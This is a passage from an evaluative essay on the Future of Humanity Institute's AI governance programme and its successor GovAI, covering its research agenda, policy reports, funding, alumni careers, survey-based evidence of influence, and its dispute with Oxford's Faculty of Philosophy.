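*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) defines the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. Safety researchers work on building AI that does what its makers want, while governance researchers study the people and institutions that build and use it, including whether they have the incentives, time and training to do so well. For example, a company may skip a safer method it knows about because a rival is six months behind, a problem that better code will not solve but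 a law, a treaty or an inspector might.

Dafoe was already working on these questions before he moved to Oxford. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, a notice for a talk at Stanford, lists him as an assistant professor at Yale and a research associate of FHI. A group at Yale had been studying the global politics of AI since 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists a 2017 grant to Yale for his work and a 2018 grant to FHI for the same work, separate from FHI's general grant that year.

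The team was small for most of its time at FHI. GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* counts five full-time researchers. In an 80,000 Hours interview that year, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe said "almost a dozen", presumably including affiliates. GovAI's *Annual Report 2020*, which covers its last full year at Oxford, counts nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators.

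### The research agenda

Dafoe's 2018 agenda starts from a scenario in which a leading AI lab concludes that, with a major effort, it could achieve superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion or AI research within six to 24 months. Neither the lab nor its government knows which abilities will come first or how hard it will be to make them safe. Dafoe wanted researchers to work out in advance what to advise the lab and the government.

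He divided the work into three parts. The first is technical and covers how fast AI is improving and how difficult safety will be. The second is political and covers what companies, governments and the public want and how they might end up in a race. He called the third ideal governance, meaning the institutions people would choose if they could design them from scratch.

Dafoe named four possible catastrophes. Rulers could use surveillance and autonomous weapons to make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow. AI could lead a great power to start a preventive war, or speed up a crisis until nobody could control it. Somebody could build a superhuman system with the wrong goals, which was Bostrom's main fear. Competition could also gradually destroy everything people value, because anyone who pursued something other than power and wealth would fall behind.

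Dafoe argued that in all four cases the people who cause the danger bear only a small part of it, while other countries and later generations bear the rest. He concluded that building the right institutions is plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks. Calling it close to sufficient is bold, because if nobody finds out how to make a superintelligence safe, those institutions would have to be strong enough to stop anyone from building one.

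The agenda was useful because it gave newcomers a list of problems and the reading to start on them. It answered few of the questions it raised, and Dafoe warned that it could feel like a "firehose". He thanked dozens of people for their ideas, including Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, so the thinking did not all come from FHI.

### Malicious uses and China

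In February 2017 FHI hosted a workshop in Oxford on how people might deliberately use AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) grew out of the workshop and described attacks that were plausible within five years. Its best argument is that AI removes a trade-off that used to limit criminals. A fraudster could send a crude email to a million people, or study one victim and write a convincing message, but could not do both. With AI, a fraudster can have a machine research every victim. The report also predicted voice impersonation, automated hacking and targeted propaganda.

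The recommendations were mostly about getting policymakers, AI researchers and security experts to work together. The report also proposed assessing the risks of some research before publishing it, and perhaps offering access to a system without releasing it, which went against the habits of the field. A year later OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Three of the report's contributors worked at OpenAI, so the report probably had some influence there, though the same people might have reached that decision without it.

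Seven of the 26 contributors listed FHI as an affiliation, including the lead author, Miles Brundage. The rest came from Cambridge, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere. GovAI describes the report as "incubated and largely prepared" by its own team and FHI, and says more than 50 outlets covered it. The contributors would still have worried about misuse without FHI, but somebody had to bring them together and do most of the writing.

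Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* came out the same year. China's government had just made AI a national priority, and many Americans assumed China was about to overtake them. Ding compared the new strategy with China's earlier science plans and built an index of what a country needs for AI, such as chips, data and trained scientists. China scored about half as much as the United States and was ahead only on access to data. The scores depend on how Ding weighted the parts, but they gave readers a reason to doubt claims that America was losing the AI race. Ding also started a weekly newsletter translating Chinese writing on AI. Sandberg credits him with debunking several misconceptions. His report may be the programme's most original early work, because few people writing about the race could read the Chinese sources.

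### The windfall clause

AI might make a single company extremely rich. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that companies promise to give away part of any profits they could not earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI. The promise costs a company little while such profits are unlikely, and binds the company if they arrive. The rate would rise in bands, as income tax does, with each band defined by the company's profits as a percentage of world output.

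Their example is a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Profits in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268bn | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412bn | $24bn |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320bn | $464bn |
| Over 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000bn | $488bn |

O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost of the promise at $649 million in 2019, assuming the company has a 1% chance of making such profits and would then pay $488 billion every year. The $649 million is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash. They give their discount rate as 10%, but their figure implies a rate of nearly 11%. At exactly 10%, the cost would be about $1 billion. A company like Google could afford either amount.

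Shareholders might sue a company for giving so much away. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that American courts judge such a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million, and the options later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Nobody thinks the options' later value means the directors broke the law.

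O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a government tax on the money might be better, but point out that the clause needs the consent of only one company, not a political majority, and could pay people in countries that would receive none of the tax revenue. They also worry that companies would find loopholes, and offer only careful drafting as a partial remedy. A promise to share profits also does little to make the AI itself safer, which is a problem for a donor concerned with extinction.

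GovAI says the proposal inspired the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit, to start its Shared Prosperity Initiative, though that falls far short of a signed promise. In a 2020 paper, Dafoe and seven co-authors, six of them from DeepMind, argued that researchers should teach AI systems to cooperate with people and with one another. According to GovAI, this paper had a more tangible result, a $15 million foundation for research on the subject.

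### Why the programme left Oxford

In 2021 DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior job. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* gives this as the group's immediate reason for leaving Oxford. The university told the group that he could not hold both posts, and that it would lose its status as an Oxford centre if he gave up his Oxford post. GovAI had already been considering a non-profit, mainly because its administrative costs would be much lower. Most of its members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

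Sandberg writes more bluntly that the team left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty administration", and does not mention DeepMind. Oxford has never published its own account, so GovAI's paraphrase is the closest available.

GovAI's account is more specific and was written at the time, but its writer had good reason to be tactful, since several FHI staff still needed the university's approval to join the new organisation. Sandberg wrote after FHI had closed and could write freely. The accounts are compatible. The DeepMind job probably decided when the group left, while the hiring freeze made leaving attractive. Oxford's refusal was also easy to defend, because a university centre that studies the regulation of AI companies would otherwise have had a director employed by one of them.

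The new organisation relaunched in October 2021 in the same building as FHI. Ben Garfinkel became acting director while still heading FHI's own AI governance team, according to GovAI's relaunch notice. GovAI had raised $3.8 million by the end of the year. Garfinkel wrote that it had gained flexibility in hiring, fundraising and starting new programmes, which FHI badly lacked at the time.

### GovAI since independence

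GovAI grew slowly at first and then very fast. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026) give most of these figures.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Not given | $6.1m | $11.9m |
| Full-time staff at year's end | About 20 | 30 | 40 |
| People on three-month fellowships | 24 | 36 | 81 |
| Applications for fellowships | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |

GovAI moved from Oxford to London in April 2025, and its spending that year includes the one-off cost of fitting out the London office. For 2026, it planned to open an office in Washington, have about 100 fellows and expand its research team by 25–50%.

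GovAI's funding still comes largely from the circle of donors that supported FHI. By July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Both were still funding it in 2025. GovAI has said it wants to rely less on a small number of donors.

GovAI's fellowships are probably its most valuable product. Each fellow spends three months on a supervised research project and meets people in the field. About 60% have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. In a survey of former fellows, the average respondent thought the programme had advanced their career by a year and would increase their impact by 50%, though fellows are not neutral judges of their own impact. GovAI also accepts fewer than one applicant in 200, and those it accepts would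 often have entered the field without the fellowship.

GovAI's research has become much more practical than the 2018 agenda. In 2023 Markus Anderljung, its head of policy, and many co-authors set out how governments could regulate "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. They proposed safety standards, a duty to tell regulators about new models and, possibly, a licence to release them. GovAI researchers also helped write a 2024 report on why computing power is the easiest part of AI to regulate. Advanced chips are physical objects made by very few companies, so governments can count them or withhold them, whereas data and algorithms can spread unseen.

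Luca Righetti's 2025 study of bioterrorism is a good example of the newer style. Companies test whether their models help with biology, but a government can't tell from a test score how many people might die. Righetti supposes that AI lets an extra 10% of people with science degrees make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. He estimates that this raises the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15% to 1%, which would mean about 12,000 more deaths a year on average. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends on a few very rare disasters. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work arrived at similar medians, but all the forecasters were highly uncertain.

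### Influence on laws, companies and governments

The clearest case of influence on law is in Europe. The EU's AI Act puts general duties on companies that make the most powerful models, and a Code of Practice explains how they can meet them. Anderljung was one of the vice-chairs who drafted the Code. Many others contributed too, including the director of LawAI, a legal research institute with 28 staff, who advised the EU's AI Office on the Code, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*.

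In Britain, GovAI has lent staff to the government's technology department and its AI Security Institute. It has also written papers with the institute on safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one version, a developer argues that its model is too bad at hacking to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. In November 2024, GovAI and the institute held a conference on the safety frameworks that AI companies had promised to write. These frameworks set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous and what the company will do before a model develops them. GovAI says it gave several companies feedback on their frameworks, but it doesn't name the companies or any changes they made.

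GovAI's researchers also helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that several governments support. In the United States, GovAI advised on standards and chip export controls, though it says it did less there in 2024 than in Europe.

All of this is good evidence that officials and companies want GovAI's advice, but much weaker evidence that the advice has changed any law or framework, because nobody has identified a clause that exists only because of GovAI.

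The programme's people may matter more than its papers. Jade Leung, an early member of Dafoe's team, later worked at OpenAI. In November 2025 she was the prime minister's adviser on AI and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, which tests new models for the British government. At the start of 2026 Garfinkel was GovAI's executive director and Anderljung was its director of policy and research. Dafoe went to DeepMind, where in 2021 he headed the team on long-term AI strategy and governance. He stayed on as GovAI's president and an adviser, and left its board in 2024.

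### Critics of this kind of research

Dafoe's move to DeepMind drew immediate criticism. A commenter on the 2021 announcement saw a severe conflict of interest in having a Google employee help lead an organisation that studies how governments should regulate companies like Google. The commenter argued that even an honest researcher may avoid questions that would embarrass a colleague's employer, and recommended an interview about a study comparing big technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's.

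GovAI replied that people with a conflict of interest would stay out of the decisions it affected, and that it wanted a board without a majority from industry. It also adopted a written policy and said it did not take money from private companies. But four of the five members of its first advisory board had potential conflicts of interest. Dafoe worked for DeepMind, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's board, and Ajeya Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder.

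In November 2023, Toner and McCauley were among the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, which weakens the suspicion that such ties produce loyalty. GovAI has also published work that AI companies may not welcome, such as a rubric for grading their safety frameworks and a critique of policies that let a company relax its safeguards because a competitor has released a similar model.

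A subtler form of the complaint, and a fair one, is that GovAI usually proposes rules that the largest companies could accept. The windfall clause relies on a voluntary promise, companies write their own safety frameworks, and a licence that Google can afford may keep a small rival out of the market. Several people who worked for leading AI companies co-wrote the 2023 paper on regulation. The best reply is that regulation requires people who understand how these companies work, and few such people work anywhere else. GovAI has also studied outside checks, including third-party reviews of whether a company is following its own framework.

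Other critics think that researchers like Dafoe worry about the wrong harms. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, well-known researchers on AI ethics, argued that talk of hypothetical future risks distracts from what companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. They were responding to an open letter on pausing AI, which GovAI did not write, but their criticism largely applies to the 2018 agenda too. Dafoe said he had concentrated on extreme risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and donors who already gave them priority.

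Dafoe added that the most important risks need not be the extreme ones, and his agenda includes inequality, surveillance and lost jobs. GovAI has since studied public opinion, privacy in Covid tracing apps and the effect of AI on employment. Its researchers now disagree with Gebru more about how much to blame the companies than about which subjects matter. In 2018, though, its work offered little help to people who had already lost a job or a loan because of a faulty algorithm.

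Open Philanthropy, GovAI's main funder, admitted in 2020 that it often could not tell whether achieving a policy goal would be good or bad. Stricter rules in America and Europe might reduce the danger from AI, or might move its development to countries with lower standards. In an example with invented numbers, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so each expected unit costs $25,000. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing equal harm, the cost doubles to $50,000. Much of GovAI's research is meant to find out which goals are worth pursuing, so its value depends partly on whether it reduces that doubt before governments act.

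### FHI's share of the credit

FHI gave Dafoe's programme a start, a name, an Oxford address, and colleagues who had been thinking about superintelligence for years, when most political scientists would have found the subject absurd. In 2020 he wrote that FHI had immersed his team in "good ideas, brilliant people, and a truly long-term perspective". An Oxford post probably helped him recruit and made it easier for journalists and officials to take the first reports seriously.

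Most of the credit for GovAI's work since 2021 belongs to people other than FHI's donors. GovAI spent about $18 million in 2024 and 2025, nearly as much as the $20.4 million in Open Philanthropy's eight listed grants to FHI. If GovAI's later work counts as a return on the grants to FHI, this later spending must count as a cost too. FHI's donors can fairly claim credit for the early reports, a share of the first recruits' careers, and some of the head start GovAI had when ChatGPT led governments to want advice on AI.

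The field would almost certainly have formed without FHI. Dafoe already had a group at Yale and a grant to pay for it. Cambridge had two centres working on related questions, and Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI governance at the University of California and think tanks in Washington. In 2019 it backed the new Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. But these groups were not independent of FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed FHI, helped set up one of the Cambridge centres, and three early members of the Georgetown centre, including Toner, were also GovAI affiliates.

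Without FHI, Dafoe would probably have built a similar group in the United States a year or two later. It might have known more about Washington and less about Brussels and London, where GovAI had its clearest influence. Leung and Ding, who were both students at Oxford when they joined him, might have entered the field later or not at all.

Oxford continued to work on AI governance after GovAI left. The Oxford Martin School now has an AI Governance Initiative, where Toby Ord is a senior researcher. Robert Trager, one of its directors, is also GovAI's lead on international governance, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

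## Alumni and how much of their success the institute can claim

Many people besides GovAI's staff spent time at FHI and went on to prominent jobs. According to Ough, the institute "produced a generation of researchers and leaders". If it did, they may be the best return its donors got, but FHI may only have hired early people who would have succeeded anyway.

### How people came to FHI

FHI offered to extend only about 30% of its short contracts. Sandberg defends these contracts because they let the institute take a chance on people who might not work out. He thinks they also kept away careerists and left people who loved the work. By his account, the Faculty's rules made it impossible to hire anyone without a conventional academic background. In practice, that meant hiring postdocs from elite universities, who tend to do well wherever they go.

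FHI's vacancies attracted plenty of interest, but Sandberg recalls that the candidates often cared only about a narrow topic. FHI therefore decided to train its own researchers, and in 2018 it launched Cotton-Barratt's Research Scholars Programme, which paid scholars a salary for two years. According to FHI's *Research Scholars Programme*, scholars kept most of their time for their own projects. They could also do up to four six-week projects a year under a supervisor, and in the second year they spent three to six months on a larger project. Each scholar met a personal adviser every fortnight. The work didn't have to be research, and scholars also advised the Czech and British governments on Covid-19 and the Mexican government on its AI strategy, ran summer schools, and built forecasting software.

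Nine people started the programme in October 2018, from about 150 applicants, and the next round took ten from about 250, according to a forum discussion, *What percentage of people would you estimate were chosen from cold applications?* Those are 6% and 4% of applicants, or slightly more counting the few who turned down an offer. One of the selectors recalled that just under half of the successful applicants had been unknown to everyone on the committee, and that he had spoken only once to about half of the rest. The programme was therefore more open to people the selectors didn't know than FHI's ties to effective altruism might suggest.

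About 11 of the first 19 scholars gave their opinions in the same discussion. One called joining the best career decision available at the time. Another, who had written a mathematics thesis with little supervision, struggled at FHI because there was no longer a clear way to tell whether a paper was good or the work was going too slowly. A third said the programme had helped much more with personal growth and "soft skills" than with career or altruistic impact. The programme's own manager collected and lightly edited these early opinions.

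FHI's doctoral scholarships began in 2019–20. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* promised full funding, a desk at FHI and the chance to join the scholars' activities. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Open Positions at FHI*, candidates had to apply for an Oxford doctorate before they applied to FHI, so they needed to satisfy both the university and the institute.

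Interns and visitors stayed for shorter periods. In 2020 FHI took over a summer fellowship from the Centre for Effective Altruism and ran it online for six weeks, with 27 fellows from about 300 applicants. The organisers, Rose Hadshar and Eliana Lorch, assessed it in *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*. Fellows rated it 8.6 out of 10 on average compared with what they would otherwise have done, where 5 seems to have meant no difference. The median fellow already knew five people to ask for advice about the long-term future, and met six more. By the organisers' estimates, staff and mentors spent a total of 700 to 760 hours on the fellowship, or about 27 hours per fellow, and there were stipends on top of that. The organisers concluded that it was clearly worth running but not clearly an outstanding success. They also admitted that they hadn't deliberately tried to draw out criticism,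 so the ratings are probably too high.

### Where the alumni went

Ten research scholars, the first to finish the programme, left in autumn 2020, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* lists the plans of eight. Three had jobs at FHI, more than at any other employer, and one of them managed the programme they had just finished. Two went on to further degrees. The other three went to a think tank at Georgetown University, Oxford's new institute for AI ethics, and a new forecasting organisation with a $200,000 grant.

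The table lists better-known alumni who went on to lead or found something, excluding GovAI's. Each post has a date because people in this field change jobs often, and some will have moved since.

| Person | Role and dates at FHI | Tie to FHI | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong | AI safety researcher, from 2011 | Long | Co-founder of an AI safety start-up (2024) |
| Nick Beckstead | Research fellow, until 2014 | Fairly short | Chief executive of the FTX Future Fund (2022) |
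| Owain Evans | AI safety researcher, 2010s to at least 2021 | Long | Head of Truthful AI, a research non-profit (2025) |
| Ozzie Gooen | Research scholar, until 2020 | Fairly short | Founder of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (2020) |
| Katja Grace | Worked with FHI staff on the 2016 survey of AI researchers | Loose | Head of AI Impacts (2024) |
| Jan Leike | Researcher, before mid-2017 | Brief | Former head of alignment at OpenAI, then at Anthropic (2024) |
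| Robert Long | Head of research on digital minds, early 2020s | Fairly short | Head of Eleos AI, which studies the welfare of AI systems (2025) |
| Jason Matheny | Alumnus, role and dates uncertain | Loose | President of RAND, an American policy research institute (from 2022) |
| Piers Millett | Biosecurity researcher, from 2016 | Long | Head of IBBIS, which promotes safeguards in biotechnology (2024) |
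| Cassidy Nelson | Research scholar until 2020, then co-head of the biosecurity team | Long | Head of biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (2024) |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Manager, early 2010s | Long | Founding executive director of CSER in Cambridge (2010s) |
| Andrew Snyder-Beattie | Five years, latterly as director of research | Long | Head of biosecurity at Open Philanthropy (2025) |

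The list is impressive for an institute that never had more than about 40 staff. But two of the most prominent people on it, Matheny and Leike, have some of the weakest ties to FHI. Leike had written a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning before he came, and an AI company would surely have hired him anyway. Grace already had her own organisation when she worked with FHI on the survey.

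Even a longer stay might have changed little. Beckstead had already written his doctoral thesis, at Rutgers University in New Jersey, on the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future, so he didn't need FHI to persuade him of it. Gooen had launched a popular tool for making estimates under uncertainty before he became a scholar, and he later founded an organisation to build more such tools.

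FHI has a better claim to the success of people who changed direction there. Ó hÉigeartaigh came with a doctorate in genomics and ended up running CSER, and it is hard to see how he would have got that job without the one at FHI. Nelson's case is similar but less certain, because she was already working on infectious disease. She joined as a trainee and was jointly running a team within two years.

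### Separating selection from effect

FHI chose people it expected to succeed. It wanted scholars with "high potential to do great work", and it set them a written application, a trial task and an interview to find out who had it. If the selectors were any good, their choices would have had better careers than the people they rejected even if FHI had then taught them nothing. The difference between the two groups is therefore

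observed difference = what FHI added + the advantage the chosen people already had

Suppose, to use invented figures, that FHI picks ten scholars from 250 applicants, and ten years later someone counts how many of the ten lead a research team.

| Group | People | Leading a team | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| All rejected applicants | 240 | 12 | 5% |
| The ten rejected applicants who came closest | 10 | 4 | 40% |

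The programme appears to have raised a person's chances by 45 percentage points in a comparison with everyone it rejected, but by only 10 points in a comparison with the ten applicants who nearly got in. The selectors could hardly tell those ten from the people they accepted, so the 10-point figure is much closer to what FHI added, and the other 35 points come from choosing strong applicants.

FHI knew about this problem and collected some of the right evidence. In *AMA*, an online question session, Cotton-Barratt (2020) said he and his colleagues were comparing scholars with some people who had nearly joined. They also asked scholars what they would otherwise have done, and expected to check on them again after a few years. He did not plan to publish any of it, because protecting the privacy of so few people would be hard.

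The analysis would also have included too few people to reveal anything but a very large effect. If one more of the ten near-misses in the table had come to lead a team, the programme's apparent effect would have disappeared. A researcher would need about 380 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points by the usual statistical standard. At ten scholars a year, recruiting that many would take 38 years.

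Rejected applicants are also an imperfect comparison, because a rejection may discourage them, which would make FHI look better than it was. People who turned down an offer don't work either, because they presumably had better options. The cleanest test would be to choose among the finalists by lottery, though few employers would agree to that.

The hiring freeze may have created something similar by accident. If FHI had already ranked the candidates when its recruitment of scholars failed in January 2021, then the top candidates were people it wanted but couldn't hire, for reasons unrelated to their ability. Somebody with access to the list could look up what they are doing now. Comparing them with earlier scholars would have to allow for the boom in AI jobs since 2021, but it would take little work.

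The effect could even be negative. When a questioner asked Cotton-Barratt to imagine that the programme had achieved nothing, he pictured scholars doing fairly good work who would have done more elsewhere. He suggested that ordinary academic pressure might motivate people surprisingly well, or that FHI might be creating a community that was too inward-looking. One scholar's comments support the second worry. This person had given fewer talks and gone to fewer conferences than in two years at a previous employer, and saw few incentives at FHI to deal with the outside world.

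FHI did take one sensible precaution by advising people not to apply if they already knew what they wanted to work on or had a better opportunity. That would have turned away some of the applicants the programme could help least. It deserves some credit from donors for this, although nobody can measure how many people took the advice.

Several organisations can also claim credit for the same person. A student might discover existential risk through a university group, get advice from a careers charity, spend two years at FHI and then win a grant to start a laboratory. If losing any one of these four sources of help would have made her give up, each had a counterfactual impact equal to her whole career. Donors to each could truthfully claim that impact, but adding their claims together would count her career four times.

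### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

The best evidence on this subject is a survey by Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder, which asked people what had helped them. Of the 242 people invited in autumn 2020, 217 answered. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most were doing or considering work to improve the long-term future, and that the funder or its advisers expected their careers to be especially valuable. The questionnaire probably took about three hours, for which each person could claim $200 or give it to charity.

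In part of the survey, respondents said how each of 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups connected with effective altruism had affected their positive impact on the world. Open Philanthropy turned the answers into what it called impact points.

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Helped me a lot | 10 |
| Helped me | 3 |
| Slightly helped me | 1 |
| Neutral, or no significant contact | 0 |
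| Slightly hindered me | −1 |
| Hindered me | −3 |
| Hindered me a lot | −10 |

Open Philanthropy told respondents to use each of the two extreme answers at most three times. They could give more than one answer for the same item, and Open Philanthropy averaged those answers. Someone who said FHI had both helped and slightly hindered them therefore gave it (3 − 1) ÷ 2, or one point. Each item's score was its share of all the points. In a second version, Open Philanthropy multiplied each person's points by its guess at the value of that person's career.

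The choice of 1, 3 and 10 points for the three answers affects the ranking. An item that helped six people a lot gets 60 points, and so does an item that helped 20 people to the ordinary degree. If the answers were worth 1, 2 and 3 points instead, the first item would get 18 and the second 40. Open Philanthropy therefore also used three other measures, such as how often people named something unprompted, and recommended giving all four about equal weight.

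Rose puts FHI among the seven items that seemed most influential across several measures. The others were Bostrom's works, listed separately from FHI, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and the works of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. No item got more than 10% of the points. Rose had thought it plausible that a few efforts would have more than 100 times the effect of the rest, but the distribution was flatter, with the top item getting about 40 times as many points as the bottom one.

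People also named, in their own words, the four things that had most increased their impact. Fewer than 16 of the 217 named FHI, but it still came fifth in the unweighted count. Most answers, which included things like a supportive family, were too varied to classify under a particular person, organisation or piece of writing.

This gives FHI's donors better evidence than a list of famous alumni would, because it includes people who never worked there. It suggests that FHI was one of about half a dozen important influences on this group, and that Bostrom's writing also mattered. Donors can claim only part of the credit for that writing, because the score also covers papers he published before FHI existed.

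The survey's biggest limitation is that it covers mainly success stories. Someone who read Bostrom, found the subject repellent and went into another career would not have received an invitation, nor would a scholar who left FHI discouraged and gave up on the field. Rose acknowledges this and expects the survey to reveal little about how many people these ideas drove away.

The respondents were also unusually well educated. According to Rose (2021), *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, 39% of those who answered had a doctorate or were working on one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. Some of the advisers who suggested names worked for organisations on the list, and leaders of several of those organisations, including FHI, commented on the survey's design. The funder could see who gave each answer. Many respondents might have wanted a grant from it one day, so they would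 have had some reason to be kind about the organisations it supported.

Open Philanthropy's score depended heavily on the questionnaire's wording. It came first or second when the questionnaire listed it by name, but only 13th or 15th when people had to think of it themselves. Its staff suggested ignoring that result, partly because people may have been crediting it for other items it had funded. But the same effect could have raised the scores of other organisations on the list.

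The survey's timing also limits its use. Rose thinks most of the effects happened between 2015 and 2018, so the survey is little help in judging FHI's first decade, and it came too early to judge most of the research scholars. It also didn't adjust for cost, so a student group that meets in a borrowed room can get as many points as an institute with 40 salaries, even though the student group is much better value.

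### Alumni whose work may have done harm

Treating impact points as a measure of good done assumes that the respondents were right that their work made the world better. OpenAI did much better when Open Philanthropy weighted the answers by the value of people's careers, because OpenAI's employees had high weights and tended to credit their employer with increasing their impact. Anyone who thinks that OpenAI made AI more dangerous would count many of those points as negative. People disagree in the same way about some of FHI's alumni.

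Leike is the clearest example, because he helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety method that also made chatbots easier to sell. His defenders answer that companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful, perhaps one that taught the models less about what people want. Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken second place to products.

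Leopold Aschenbrenner had a much slighter connection, as an FHI intern who worked with the economist Philip Trammell on how economic growth affects existential risk. He later joined OpenAI, and in 2024 he published a series of essays predicting that AI would match human researchers by about 2027 and urging the United States to stay ahead of China. He also called for better security and more research on alignment, but critics thought the essays encouraged the kind of race that Bostrom had warned about. He then started an investment fund that bets on AI.

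Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He and his team resigned when FTX collapsed in November 2022, and many of their grantees lost money they had been counting on. Beckstead and his team were not responsible for the fraud at FTX, but the scandal seriously damaged the movement that had supported FHI.

A few such cases could matter more than all the others. If nine alumni each do one unit of good and a tenth does 12 units of harm, the total is negative, although 90% of them did well. A donor who believes in hits-based giving should expect that one career might do most of the harm, just as one might do most of the good, and should apply the same standard to both. Matheny, the president of RAND, and Aschenbrenner, an intern, each had only a loose or brief connection with FHI, so a donor who claims credit for Matheny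 has to accept some responsibility for Aschenbrenner's essays.

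## 2018 to 2024: the conflict with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and the closure

Sandberg blames the Faculty for many of the departures that created FHI's network of alumni. He says the institute lost its lead researchers and a promising group of junior ones because of a freeze on hiring and fundraising. The freeze followed years of smaller disputes, mostly about paperwork.

### From paperwork to a hiring freeze

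FHI was on bad terms with the Faculty's administrators long before it became rich. When Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived as its manager in 2011, his colleagues saw the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him once a month to talk through FHI's plans. Nearly all of them were possible, but FHI had sometimes skipped a required step or failed to tell somebody who needed to know, which made a lot of extra work for the administrator. After that, the administrator regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet its deadlines, and he once worked on Easter Monday to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

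Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse when Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty in 2018. Timpson has not given his side. Also in 2018, FHI won the largest donation in the Faculty's history and took on its first research scholars, so the Faculty's administrators would have had far more FHI work whoever was chair.

Many of the disputes were over small matters. The university criticised FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Ough also heard about a SIM card that FHI bought for a guest and forgot to cancel, which left the Faculty paying the monthly bill. A commenter on *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* had heard that the university told FHI to remove its office plants because it could not commit to watering them.

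In 2019 FHI's staff compiled a list of risks to the institute itself and voted on the entries. Many people suggested some kind of administrative trouble, and some mentioned a hiring freeze. Ough reports that the freeze still came as a shock when it began in late 2020. Bostrom told Ough that he wishes he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020, when rules and procedures were multiplying.

A temporary hiring freeze would have been unremarkable during the pandemic, but this one applied to FHI in particular. The Global Priorities Institute, a younger group in the same Faculty that studies how to do the most good, was still recruiting long after FHI had to stop. The fundraising ban is even harder to explain as a way to save money, because a university short of money does not usually turn donors away. A more charitable explanation is that FHI already had a large grant it could not spend, and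 new gifts would have committed the Faculty to more appointments that it couldn't process. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the purpose of the restrictions was to throttle FHI's work.

### Cotton-Barratt's letter and the departures

FHI tried to go above the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to suggest to the vice-chancellor, who runs the university, that the institute should have more autonomy. According to FHI's staff, this was poorly received. The request may have been sensible, but a university has good reason to be wary when a large donor asks it to change who controls one of its institutes.

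In August 2021 Cotton-Barratt resigned in a letter to Bostrom that he also shared with staff and some of FHI's allies. Ough, who has read the letter, describes it as gentle in tone and serious in substance. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with his staff, and harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university.

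The letter eventually reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. The Faculty, which was in dispute with FHI, could now read a senior insider's opinion that FHI's director was partly to blame. Bostrom considered the letter well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and told Ough that it set FHI back administratively by about a year. Cotton-Barratt says he wrote it hoping to help FHI improve.

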